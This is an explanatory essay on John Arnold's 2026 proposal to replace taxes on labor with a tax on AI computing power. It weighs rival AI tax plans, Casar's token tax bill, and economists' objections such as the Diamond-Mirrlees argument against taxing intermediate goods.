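# John Arnold's proposal to move taxes from labor to computing power

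## John Arnold's post and the taxes it would change

A compute tax is a tax on the processing power, known in the industry as compute, that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most compute comes from specialized chips in large buildings called data centers. In a spring 2026 post on the social network X, John Arnold, an American billionaire and philanthropist who made his fortune trading natural gas, argued for such a tax. According to a one-sentence paraphrase in the economist Vance Ginn's *Don’t Tax Capital—Or Compute*, Arnold's remedy for a coming backlash against AI was to shift taxes from labor to compute, which would make AI's benefits easier for average voters to see. The backlash is public and political opposition to AI, including its data centers.

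Arnold's proposal is what economists call a tax swap, in which a government raises one tax and uses the revenue to cut another. A tax on compute would pay for lower taxes on earnings from work. Arnold tied the swap to a prediction that people will be slower to turn against AI if they can see that it benefits them.

Arnold posted his proposal by May 8, 2026, because Ginn's response was online by then, and he probably posted it by May 6. *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano, 2026) mentions Arnold's views on taxing AI and links his name to a Wall Street Journal article on compute taxes. *WSJ* (2026), a short notice from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, dates that article to May 6. If the article included Arnold's view, as the link suggests, he had posted by then.

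Readers interpret the post differently. Ginn takes it as a political point that workers who see AI enriching its owners while the government keeps taxing wages may turn against AI. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, thinks Arnold "captured the general sentiment" behind such taxes and sees a worry about redistribution. The first reading calls for testing whether a swap would calm voters, and the second for testing how much money it would redistribute. A swap could do either without the other.

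### What Arnold thought about taxes in 2025

Arnold started at 21 as the most junior trader on his desk at Enron, the Houston energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. By 25 he was head trader. He later founded a hedge fund, Centaurus, and left energy trading after 17 years. With his wife, Laura, he now co-chairs Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy with about 150 staff that pays for research on social programs and works with policymakers to apply it.

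Arnold set out his views on tax a year before the post, in Conversations with Tyler's *John Arnold on Trading, Energy, and Evidence-Based Philanthropy* (2025), an interview recorded on April 28, 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how he would fix the tax laws if he were Congress, the president and the Supreme Court at once. Arnold said it is "easier to turn dials than to start something new," so governments keep adjusting the taxes they already have. He said most people agree that they would rather tax bad things than good ones, but that taxes on harmful things such as carbon and sugar, which economists call Pigouvian taxes after Arthur Pigou, are extraordinarily hard to get started in the United States.

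He also preferred taxing money people have already made to taxing money they have yet to make, because he expected fewer distortions. A tax on next year's earnings can change what people do next year, but they can't change what they earned last year. He thought no government could implement a wealth tax, so he instead criticized a rule called the step-up in basis, which he called "the original sin of the tax code."

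An asset's basis is the starting price from which the tax code measures a gain. Suppose a woman buys shares for $10,000 and they grow to $1 million. If she sells, she owes capital gains tax on $990,000. If she dies still holding them, her heirs' basis "steps up" to $1 million, and no one ever pays capital gains tax on the $990,000. Arnold had similar complaints about institutions that live on old money. He would require foundations, including his own, to pay out slightly more each year than they can expect to earn after inflation, so that they shrink unless they raise new donations.

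Arnold also recalled that communities once competed for data centers. They accepted few jobs in exchange for tax revenue, and often gave part of that revenue back to the developer. Then residents noticed the power bills. New electricity supply costs more than the existing average, so a large new customer can raise the price for everybody. Jurisdictions had begun to fight the projects, he said, because they saw an eyesore that brought few jobs and higher bills. He was describing one part of the AI backlash a full year before he proposed a way to limit it.

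The labor half of the 2026 proposal fits well with all this. Most people consider work a good thing, and Congress can cut a payroll tax by changing a number in an existing law, which is about as simple as tax changes get.

The compute half is more awkward. A federal compute tax would be something new, with its own definitions, forms and collectors. It is also unclear whether Arnold regards compute as harmful. If he does, he is proposing the type of tax he had called extraordinarily hard to begin. If he does not, his preference for taxing bad things gives the idea no support, and he needs a different argument for it. His preference for taxing past gains does not help much either, since a compute tax would fall on chips that companies have yet to buy and on work those chips have yet to do. (Taxes on wages look forward in the same way, so on this score the swap is roughly a draw.)

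Arnold's 2025 answers already included a way to tax the winners from AI, which was to end the step-up in basis at death. Bunn and Muresiano observe that AI companies' shares have risen dramatically without yet producing matching taxable profits, and that investors who sell could owe capital gains tax. Because of the step-up, investors who hold their shares until death would never owe it. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* includes ending the step-up among the options for taxing income from capital more heavily as AI spreads. Arnold may have preferred a tax on compute because voters would recognize it as a tax on AI, whereas hardly anyone understands the rules on basis. This is a guess, though it would fit his emphasis on visible benefits.

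### The taxes on a $60,000 salary

The United States taxes labor mainly through two federal taxes, the payroll tax and the individual income tax. Payroll taxes fund Social Security and part of Medicare, the public pension and health insurance programs for older people. The employer and the worker each pay 7.65 percent of an ordinary salary. The individual income tax applies to wages and other income, at rates that rise in steps as income increases.

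A single worker without children who earns $60,000 in 2026 and has no other income owes no income tax on the first $16,100, which the standard deduction exempts. The worker owes 10 percent on the first $12,400 of the remaining $43,900 and 12 percent on the other $31,500.

| Federal tax on a $60,000 salary, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax, employer's half | $4,590 |
| Payroll tax, worker's half | $4,590 |
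| Income tax | $5,020 |
| Total | $14,200 |

The employer spends $64,590 and the worker takes home $50,390, before any state tax. The $14,200 difference, called the tax wedge, is 22 percent of what the employer spends. Nearly two-thirds of it is payroll tax. At this salary, payroll tax is larger than income tax once the employer's half is counted, though people who hear "lower taxes on work" probably think of income tax first.

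Andrew Yang, known for his support of a universal basic income, called for taxing AI instead of labor before Arnold did. Angelo (2026) reported Yang's view in March in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*. According to the same article, individual income taxes, which both men would cut, raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* puts individual income and payroll taxes at over three-quarters of American tax revenue. Both figures overstate the tax on work somewhat, because the income tax also covers interest, dividends and capital gains.

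### Two forms of compute tax

A compute tax can fall on equipment or on use. Albrecht, drawing on a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, describes a tax on equipment as a tax on a stock (existing chips and data centers) and a tax on use as a tax on a flow (the text, images and services they produce). His impression is that most proposals would tax equipment.

The usual measure of AI use is the token, a small unit of text or data that an AI model processes. In English, a token is often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies bill many business customers by the token, so they already count tokens for those sales. A token tax could add a fixed charge per token or take a percentage of AI sales.

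For example, a hypothetical yearly tax of 5 percent on a $40,000 chip would cost its owner $2,000 whether or not the chip was used. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would cost nothing while the chip was idle and would rise with the number of tokens it helped produce. Only the equipment tax would therefore give the owner a reason to sell an idle chip. A fixed charge per token would also take a larger share of the price of tokens from a small, cheap model than from a large, expensive one, which a percentage tax on sales would avoid.

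The two forms also tend to have different payers. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalog from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) lists data center operators as the payers of a computer equipment tax, and AI companies or their business customers as the payers of a token tax. A company that pays a tax may not bear its full cost, because it may be able to raise its prices.

Measuring use gets harder when a legislator has to define it in a bill. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing", and Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes is a few pages of plain text. The amount of data is a poor guide to how much calculation a machine does with it. A tax on kilobytes would charge a small model and a very large one the same for reading the same few pages, even though the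 large one may do hundreds of times more arithmetic.

### An idea on its way into the mainstream

The Journal's May 6 article was titled "What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?" According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarized it the next day, the Journal found that a growing number of economists, investors and policy advocates were taking the tax seriously. It described two models, a tax on companies that operate data centers and a tax on businesses and consumers based on the tokens they use. Both models descend from the robot tax that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in 2017 to make up for the labor that robots displaced.

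Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, told the Journal that half a year earlier hardly anyone outside a few small groups was talking about a compute tax. "It really has become much more mainstream in the last three months," he said. He was describing the idea's spread, not endorsing it, and his paper with Lockwood is critical of taxing AI infrastructure.

Supporters of the idea wanted different things from it. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told the Journal that a compute tax was a sensible way "to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Yang wanted the revenue to go directly to ordinary people rather than into the general budget. Arnold wanted to lower taxes on work and thereby reduce hostility to AI. These aims can conflict, because a compute tax that sharply slows automation leaves less compute to tax and less money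 for payroll tax cuts. Arnold's swap works best if AI keeps growing and the tax does little to slow it, which is nearly the opposite of what Johnson wanted.

Events over the following months supported Korinek's view, at least in Washington. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described progressive proposals ranging from taxes on tokens to an excise tax (a tax on one particular product or activity) on the energy that data centers use. In August, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, called for an excise tax on data centers and an end to their use of certain federal tax breaks (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Kelly's bill was under discussion by October. These proposals are a long way from becoming law, and most came from one party.

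### What Arnold left undecided

Ginn's paraphrase, which centers on shifting taxes from labor to compute, does not specify what would be taxed. Equipment and tokens are the obvious candidates, but Ramzanali also lists taxes on data centers' electricity, emissions and gross receipts, and on AI companies' revenue. Some of these are only loosely taxes on compute. An electricity tax, for instance, would reward a company for buying more efficient chips, even if it then did more computing with them.

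The phrase also doesn't specify a rate, so nobody can tell how large a cut in other taxes the swap could pay for. Cutting the worker's half of the payroll tax by one percentage point would save the person earning $60,000 $600 a year, while cutting it by a tenth of a point would save $60. Arnold's prediction about voters seems much more plausible if the saving is $600 than if it is $60.

Which labor tax to cut matters almost as much. Someone with no children who earns $16,000 owes no federal income tax, so a lower income tax rate wouldn't help them, but they do pay $1,224 in payroll tax. A cut in the worker's half of the payroll tax would show up on the pay stub. A cut in the employer's half would show up only if the employer passed it on as a raise, and the worker might well credit the employer. Since Arnold wants average voters to see the benefit, the worker's half seems the natural one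 to cut. Social Security and Medicare rely on that money, so the compute revenue would have to replace it.

Taken literally, Arnold's swap is mainly a job for Congress, because payroll taxes are federal and no state or county can cut them. A state could tax compute and lower its own income tax, if it has one. Texas, where Arnold saw many of the largest new data centers going in the 2025 interview, does not. It could collect a compute tax from them but would have no state income tax on wages to reduce. The reply from Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute (Judge is his first name) starts instead with the property taxes that data centers already pay to local governments.

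## The case for taxing computing power instead of work

Arnold made his case in a single post, so a reader has to fill in most of the argument. A full version has five premises:

1. A backlash against AI is coming. Arnold states this.
2. It is coming because most voters see AI's costs and few of its gains. Arnold implies this, since his remedy is to make the gains easier to see.
3. A cut in taxes on work would reach nearly every worker, and workers would connect it with AI. Arnold states that average voters would see the benefit. The argument also depends on how many of them would get it and whether they would give AI the credit.
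4. Compute is the natural thing to tax to pay for the cut. Arnold names compute, but Ginn's paraphrase includes no reason for choosing it.
5. Nothing else would work as well. Whether Arnold meant this turns on one small word.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that a backlash is coming. Ginn, who opposes the tax, calls the backlash real. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, thinks people already resent billionaires and automation. "The pitchforks [are] here, they're not just coming," he said, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

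The cause of voters' anger is more contested. Fortune (2026) quotes the billionaire investor Mark Cuban, who wrote in June of "the hate towards AI and the concentration and accumulation of wealth it's creating." It also describes an essay by Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT fellow, who argued that American pessimism about AI tracks the country's labor market institutions, not its culture or misinformation. So voters may be angry because they see no benefit from AI, because it makes a few people very rich, or because they could lose their jobs and have little to fall back on.

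A tax cut addresses some of these grievances better than others. Voters who can't see what they gain would see a bigger paycheck. Voters who resent concentrated wealth might care more about the tax on compute than about the cut it pays for. A lower payroll tax does little for people afraid of losing their jobs, because someone without a job has no wages to tax.

The claim that a cut would reach nearly every worker is right about the payroll tax, which applies from the first dollar of wages, but much weaker for the income tax. Angelo cites an estimate from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, that people making $100,000 or less paid about 15 percent of all income tax last year. If Congress cut everyone's income tax by the same percentage, about 85 percent of the money would go to people making more than that. A payroll tax cut would also give nothing to the many voters who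 are retired, unless they still work.

Other people have given the reasons for taxing compute. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to tax AI to pay for public jobs. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) notes that such a tax is possible because AI companies already count tokens. He adds that a tax on use would raise more money as AI spread, even if employers fired workers before the AI companies made a profit. A corporate income tax would collect little or nothing from an AI company that was still losing money. Casar also objects that the government taxes wages and not AI, so an employer who automates a job saves the payroll tax on it.

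These reasons mostly apply to Arnold's swap too. But the growth argument supports his proposal less than it supports Casar's, because a tax base that will be large in ten years can't pay for a large tax cut today.

### Whether the swap is the only way

In Ginn's paraphrase, the swap is "the way" to limit a backlash. Read literally, this means that no other policy would work. Another policy that worked would refute that, and there are plenty of candidates. A county could use data centers' property taxes to lower its residents' bills. A state could protect households from higher electricity prices, or Congress could guarantee jobs to people whom AI displaces. Arnold would need to show that none of these would calm voters, which nobody could do in a post.

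The weakest version of the claim is that the swap would help, even if other policies might help too. This is much easier to accept, but it gives Congress no reason to tax compute rather than something else. Congress could pay for the same payroll tax cut by ending the step-up in basis, which Arnold already wanted to do.

Arnold's argument is probably strongest on a reading between these two. Many taxes could pay for a tax cut for workers, but only a tax on AI would let a politician tell voters that AI had paid for it. A worker who got $600 a year from a change in capital gains rules would have no reason to think better of data centers. On this reading, Arnold can admit that other policies would help workers just as much and still hold that his is the best way to change their minds about AI. His argument then depends heavily on voters connecting the tax cut to AI, which they may not do.

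### Who else wants to tax AI or cut taxes on workers

Several prominent people have proposed taxing AI, cutting taxes on workers, or both. They differ most in what they would do with the money.

| Proposer | Tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| John Arnold | Compute | Lower taxes on labor |
| Andrew Yang | AI, citing Amodei's 3 percent | An end to taxes on labor; a basic income, among other measures |
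| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | 3 percent of revenue from the use of AI models | Redistribution in a form he left open |
| Vinod Khosla, venture capitalist, after 2028 | Capital gains, at the rates for ordinary income | People whose work AI affects, then income tax rebates for those earning under $75,000 |
| Vinod Khosla, after 2030 | 20 percent on AI compute and on robots that replace labor | Unemployment first, then wider uses |
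| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman | Corporate income, capital gains and automated labor | Less reliance on wage taxes to fund social programs |
| Bill Gates | AI tokens and robots | Help for people who lose work |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator from Massachusetts | Wealth and data centers | Investment in workers |

Yang's proposal is the closest to Arnold's. In *Tax the Bots*, Yang wrote that "we generally tax things we want less of." He wants to preserve jobs, so he would stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. He also predicted a popular backlash. But he wants the new tax to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, among other measures, and money spent on a basic income can't also replace payroll tax revenue. Yang expected a 3 percent tax to raise "billions very quickly," while the individual income tax alone raises trillions. If he had to choose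 between a basic income and a payroll tax cut, the basic income would at least reach retired and unemployed people, whom the tax cut would miss.

Khosla, like Arnold, wants to win over voters. In March he proposed ending federal income tax for anyone earning less than $100,000, starting in 2030, and urged voters to see it as something AI could do for them, according to Fortune (2026). He would pay for it by taxing capital gains, such as profits from selling shares, at the same rates as wages.

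By June his plan had become more modest. In a Financial Times essay that the website Kritik Bakis (2026) reprinted as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, he estimated that the capital gains change would raise about $400 billion a year. The money would first replace part of the income of people whose jobs AI affects, and the rest would refund the income tax of about 75 million Americans earning under $75,000. He wanted a plan that 75 million voters would support, and noted that about as many voted for Donald Trump.

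Khosla probably underestimates how much income tax those 75 million people pay. He puts it at about $75 billion, or $1,000 each on average, while the Bipartisan Policy Center's 15 percent works out to about $390 billion for everyone making $100,000 or less. Both can be right only if people making between $75,000 and $100,000 pay about four times as much as everyone below them combined. Forgoing the $390 billion would also use up nearly all the money Khosla expects from capital gains, which may be one reason the June plan has a lower cutoff.

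Khosla would also tax compute, but for a different purpose. He said he was "not a fan of innovation taxes" and would add a 20 percent token tax only after 2030, as a corrective if AI shrinks the payroll tax base. He expected it to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years, which implies taxable revenue of $750 billion to $1 trillion, and the money would go first to unemployment. He also supports a tax cut for ordinary earners, but would pay for it by taxing investors. His timing differs too, and if a backlash is coming soon, a benefit that arrives after 2028 may be too late to prevent it.

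In *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026), only Khosla proposes eliminating income tax for most Americans, although the headline attributes the idea to both men. OpenAI's policy paper, released in April, recommended shifting the tax base from payroll and labor income toward corporate income and capital gains, and suggested possible levies on automated labor. OpenAI worried that automation would shrink the wage taxes that fund Social Security and other programs.

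This is a shift from labor to capital, but it doesn't have to reduce any worker's tax bill. If automation lowers wages, the government collects less from labor even if tax rates stay the same. OpenAI avoided naming a corporate tax rate, so it's hard to tell how large a change it had in mind. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." Altman has separately supported what he calls universal basic compute, which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of cash, whereas Arnold would tax compute to pay for a benefit.

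### Taxes on AI without a matching tax cut

Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He said the tax was against his own economic interest but a reasonable solution.

In a January essay, Amodei also cited the risk of political backlash when he argued to billionaires for higher taxes on AI wealth in general. "If they don't support a good version," he wrote, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." Both he and Arnold expect a backlash. Arnold wants to give voters a reason to like AI, while Amodei wants to give rich people a reason to accept a moderate tax before voters impose a harsher one. Amodei's argument could succeed even if voters never noticed a benefit.

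Cuban favors a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Fifty cents equals Amodei's 3 percent tax only when a million tokens sell for about $16.67. On a model that sells them for $1, the same charge would be half the price. A company could owe much more under Cuban's tax than under Amodei's, or somewhat less, depending on which models it sells. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its token usage.

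Gates revived his idea of a robot tax in an August essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), and extended it to AI tokens. He wrote that an employer owes payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot at once, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that he expected governments to need the money as income tax receipts fell. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he wants the tax to make replacing people more expensive and to help those who still lose their jobs.

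Those two aims are compatible because, if the tax slows automation, it will raise less money but fewer people will need help. Arnold's proposal lacks this advantage because the cost of a payroll tax cut depends on how many people are working and what they earn. If the compute tax slowed automation, more people would keep their wages, so the cut would cost more while the compute tax raised less.

Gates expects this to be difficult. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he described a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime," at a time when politics is unusually polarized. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes taxing robots and tokens but is "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more.

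Simon Johnson's support for a compute tax to slow automation is more tentative than it sometimes sounds. The Cato Institute quotes his full phrase, "a sensible policy lever to consider," and "to consider" makes it less than an endorsement. The Reason Foundation divides supporters of the tax into people who want to slow AI down and people who expect governments to need new revenue. Arnold doesn't fit well in either group, since his main concern is how voters feel.

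Warren's proposals are the furthest from Arnold's, although they respond to some of the same resentments. She has called for new taxes on wealth and data centers so that Americans share in AI's gains. Her tax on AI companies would depend partly on how much energy their data centers use, and she would invest the proceeds in workers. Arnold said in 2025 that no government could implement a wealth tax, so the two would probably disagree about that part of her plan.

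These proposals are not replies to Arnold. Amodei's essay dates from January, and Yang's remarks and Khosla's first plan from March. Bunn and Muresiano mention Arnold and Cuban in the same sentence, but only as two billionaires with ideas about taxing AI. Ginn's account of the exchange includes only one other participant, Judge Glock. The overlap is still useful evidence because it means people with different interests arrived separately at parts of Arnold's argument. They agree much more about taxing AI than about using the money to cut taxes on work.

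### The token tax bill in Congress

Casar introduced his proposal in the House on August 6, 2026, as a bill called the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California joined him as sponsors. According to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to the tax-writing Committee on Ways and Means.

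The bill would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, sell access to them or modify them. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an entry in an online bill tracker, sets out the formula. Each year a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
- 3 percent of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

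Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services and its tokens are worth the same amount. The token calculation gives $20 million and the sales calculation gives $30 million, so the company owes the larger amount, $30 million. The token calculation gives the larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the sales, which could happen if a company gave away much of its service. If the tokens in this example were worth $2 billion, the company would owe $40 million. For most ordinary sellers, this "token tax" would work as a 3 percent tax on revenue, much like the one Amodei suggested.

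Casar explained the double calculation in an interview with the New York Times newsletter DealBook, which the business site MATR (2026) reposted as *The bill to tax A.I. tokens*. He wanted to stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token. In May he planned to guard against this by measuring computing power alongside tokens. The August bill uses revenue instead of computing power, which avoids having to define a unit of computation but makes the bill less of a compute tax.

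Open-weight models need a separate rule. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable machines can run them without buying tokens. A company running such a model would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company could easily claim another purpose. The rule might also lead some employers to switch from paid models to open ones.

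The rates would start at 2 and 3 percent and rise by formula when the U-4 unemployment rate is above 5 percent. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Casar modeled it on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Each year, up to a fifth of the fund could go to training. Casar told DealBook that he finds a small basic income for everyone "dystopic," because Americans want to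 work.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, makes what may be the best argument for its design. If Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, she says, the tax will raise little revenue, and if it is right, the country will need the money. Arnold's swap is riskier because if Congress cut payroll taxes and AI then grew slowly, Social Security would still need the lost revenue. But the bill is a kind of insurance that would pay out mainly after people lose their jobs, so most voters would notice no benefit beforehand. Arnold wants them to notice one before they turn against AI.

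Casar would also welcome slower adoption by big companies, though it would hurt Arnold's tax swap. He calls it "a feature as much as a bug," since it would give workers time to adapt.

The bill has not advanced far. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, added his name on August 20, and PolicyRisk lists no roll call votes. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though Casar could introduce it again. In September Senator Kelly introduced his own bill, which would use taxes on AI and digital advertising to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026).

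Another bill in Congress resembles the other half of Arnold's idea, cutting taxes on work. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed eliminating income tax on the first $75,000 of earnings. But Casar's tax could not pay for Booker's cut, because all its revenue would go into the jobs fund.

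## The case against a tax on computing power

Three published replies name Arnold: Ginn's in May 2026, Albrecht's on June 4, and Bunn and Muresiano's on June 5. All three reject a compute tax as the way to raise the money. None defends high taxes on work, and the first remedy on Ginn's list is "Stop punishing work."

### Ginn: only people pay taxes

Ginn starts from the principle that a machine can't pay a tax. Whoever sends the payment, the money comes from workers through lower wages, customers through higher prices, or investors through lower returns. This is also true of the payroll tax, so the principle alone can't show that taxing wages is better than taxing compute. The comparison depends on who would end up paying each tax.

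Ginn's case rests more on his belief that capital should go untaxed. He would first adjust capital gains for inflation. Suppose a man buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $13,000 after prices in general have risen 30 percent. He is no richer, but he owes tax on $3,000. Ginn would then cut the rate to zero, because he thinks a tax on capital penalizes people for saving and taking risks, and slows the investment that raises wages. Anyone who agrees has to reject a tax on chips. Arnold's disagreement with Ginn extends well beyond compute, since in 2025 he wanted to collect more tax on old capital gains.

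Ginn argues that the real problem is excessive government spending, which leads Washington to look for new things to tax. He cites Congressional Budget Office projections that federal debt held by the public will rise from about 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent by 2036. This objection applies more to a proposal like Casar's than to Arnold's, because a true swap gives the government no extra money to spend, although Congress could raise the new tax later.

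Ginn wants voters to see what government costs, because he believes that voters who feel a tax will restrain the politicians who impose it. He therefore prefers a broad tax on final consumption and opposes a value-added tax, which businesses pay at each stage of production, as too easy to hide. By his standard, Arnold's swap would move taxes in the wrong direction, because it would replace part of a tax that appears on every pay stub with one hidden in prices. Arnold, who wants voters to see a benefit from AI, might consider that an advantage.

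### Bunn and Muresiano: no special rules for AI

Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, make a more conventional case. They want simple rules, low rates, broad bases and no penalties for investment, and they see nothing in AI that changes this. The early United States relied on tariffs and excise taxes largely because the government could collect them at ports and distilleries. Better technology later let it tax broader bases, such as income. A tax on tokens or compute would return to a narrow base.

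They also object to writing tax law around forecasts. Workers and owners of capital have received roughly stable shares of national income for a century, and American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, roughly matching the number of departures. Bunn and Muresiano call predictions of a transformed labor market "pure speculation." That is slightly overstated, because there is some evidence of change. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a 2025 study in which early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI lost ground while experienced workers did not.

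Arnold's proposal rests on a forecast about voters, who could turn against AI even without mass unemployment. It also avoids a practical problem that Bunn and Muresiano warn of with funds for displaced workers, because workers wouldn't have to prove that AI had affected their jobs to get a lower payroll tax. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program helps people who lose jobs to trade, but few of those eligible use it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Khosla's plan to replace the income of people whose jobs AI affects would probably have the same problem.

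Other critics dispute the idea that the government overtaxes work and undertaxes machines. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls this the popular narrative behind AI taxes and links to a post by Arnold as an example. One well-known estimate puts the effective tax rate at around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel thinks most of that gap only reflects when companies deduct their costs. A company has always been able to deduct wages in the year it pays them, and since 2025 it has been able to do the same with equipment, so $40,000 spent on a chip and $40,000 spent on salaries reduce its taxable profit equally.

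That leaves the employer's half of the payroll tax, which Gates and Casar both say encourages companies to choose machines over workers. Michel replies that economists generally expect workers to bear it through lower pay, in which case it doesn't make them more expensive to hire. This is a decent answer to Gates and Casar but a poor one to Arnold, because if workers bear both halves, the tax takes more from them than their pay stubs show, which is a reason to cut it.

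The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, disputes the fear that AI will erode the tax base. Its paper *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that the share of income labor lost went to housing and the self-employed, not to machinery. This point matters for OpenAI's and Gates's proposals, but Arnold's doesn't depend on that fear. The Reason Foundation's objection that computing, unlike smoking, is not a vice applies more directly to Arnold's proposal, because he prefers to tax bad things.

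### Albrecht: compute is an input to everything else

Albrecht, whose reply is the most technical of the three, argues that a tax on compute raises the cost of everything companies use it for, including discovering drugs, forecasting the weather, catching fraud and running warehouses. He and the Reason Foundation borrow a comparison from Korinek and Lockwood, who wrote in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that taxing AI's infrastructure would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution."

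The comparison rests on a theorem from *Optimal Taxation and Public Production*, which the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Production is efficient when the economy can't make more of one good without making less of another or using more labor or materials. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that a government should keep production efficient even if it has to use taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work, and even if it wants to redistribute income. It should therefore not tax sales of intermediate goods, which are things that firms buy to make other things.

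In their model, households face one set of prices, *q*, and firms face another, *p*. The difference is the tax, so *q* = *p* + *t*. How well off people are depends only on *q*, and the government's problem is to choose *q* to

maximize *V*(*q*), subject to *X*(*q*) being in *G*

Here *V* is social welfare, *X* is everything households want to buy minus the labor and other things they offer to sell, and *G* is the set of everything the economy can produce.

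The government's best choice must leave no slack, meaning that the economy can't be producing less than it could. If there were slack, the government could very slightly lower the price households pay for a good that they buy and never sell, such as electricity. Demand would shift only a little, and the slack would cover the change. Somebody would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so the original choice couldn't have been the best one.

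Suppose a firm can do a task for $80 by computer or $100 by hand. A 30 percent compute tax raises the cost by computer to $104, so the firm switches to doing it by hand. The economy wastes $20 worth of resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

If the government instead taxes the finished task at 25 percent, however the firm does it, the task costs $100 by computer and $125 by hand, so the firm keeps using the computer. Its customer pays $100, as under the compute tax, but the government now collects $20. This is why Diamond and Mirrlees would tax final goods.

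The example uses a high tax rate, and the rate matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 such tasks each cost $80 to do by computer, and the costs of doing them by hand are spread evenly between $80 and $180.

| Compute tax | Tasks that switch to hand | Revenue | Wasted resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 24 | $2,342 | $29 |
| 30 percent | 240 | $18,240 | $2,880 |

At ten times the rate, ten times as many tasks switch, and each wastes ten times as much on average. The waste is a hundred times larger, while revenue is only about eight times larger. Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be," but in this example the 3 percent version wastes only about a penny for each dollar it raises. (The example leaves out investments that companies never make because of the tax, and those may well be the larger cost.)

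Albrecht and Michel also warn that the tax would build up as goods pass from firm to firm. Albrecht compares it to a 10 percent tariff on car parts that turns into a 30 percent tax on the finished car. That can't happen if the government taxes each part only once, because a 10 percent tax on parts that make up half the cost of a car adds 5 percent to that cost. The tax compounds when taxed goods go into other taxed goods. A tax on every AI sale would compound whenever a company bought AI services to build its own AI product, but a one-time tax on chips mostly wouldn't.

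The theorem has three conditions. Firms must be competitive and earn no pure profits, or the government must take any they do earn. Producers must affect other people only through the market. The government must also be able to tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate. The AI industry fits the condition about profits poorly, because training a leading model is very expensive and only a few companies can do it. But unusual profits are mainly a reason to tax profits, and Michel argues that existing taxes already reach them.

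### When a small tax on machines makes sense

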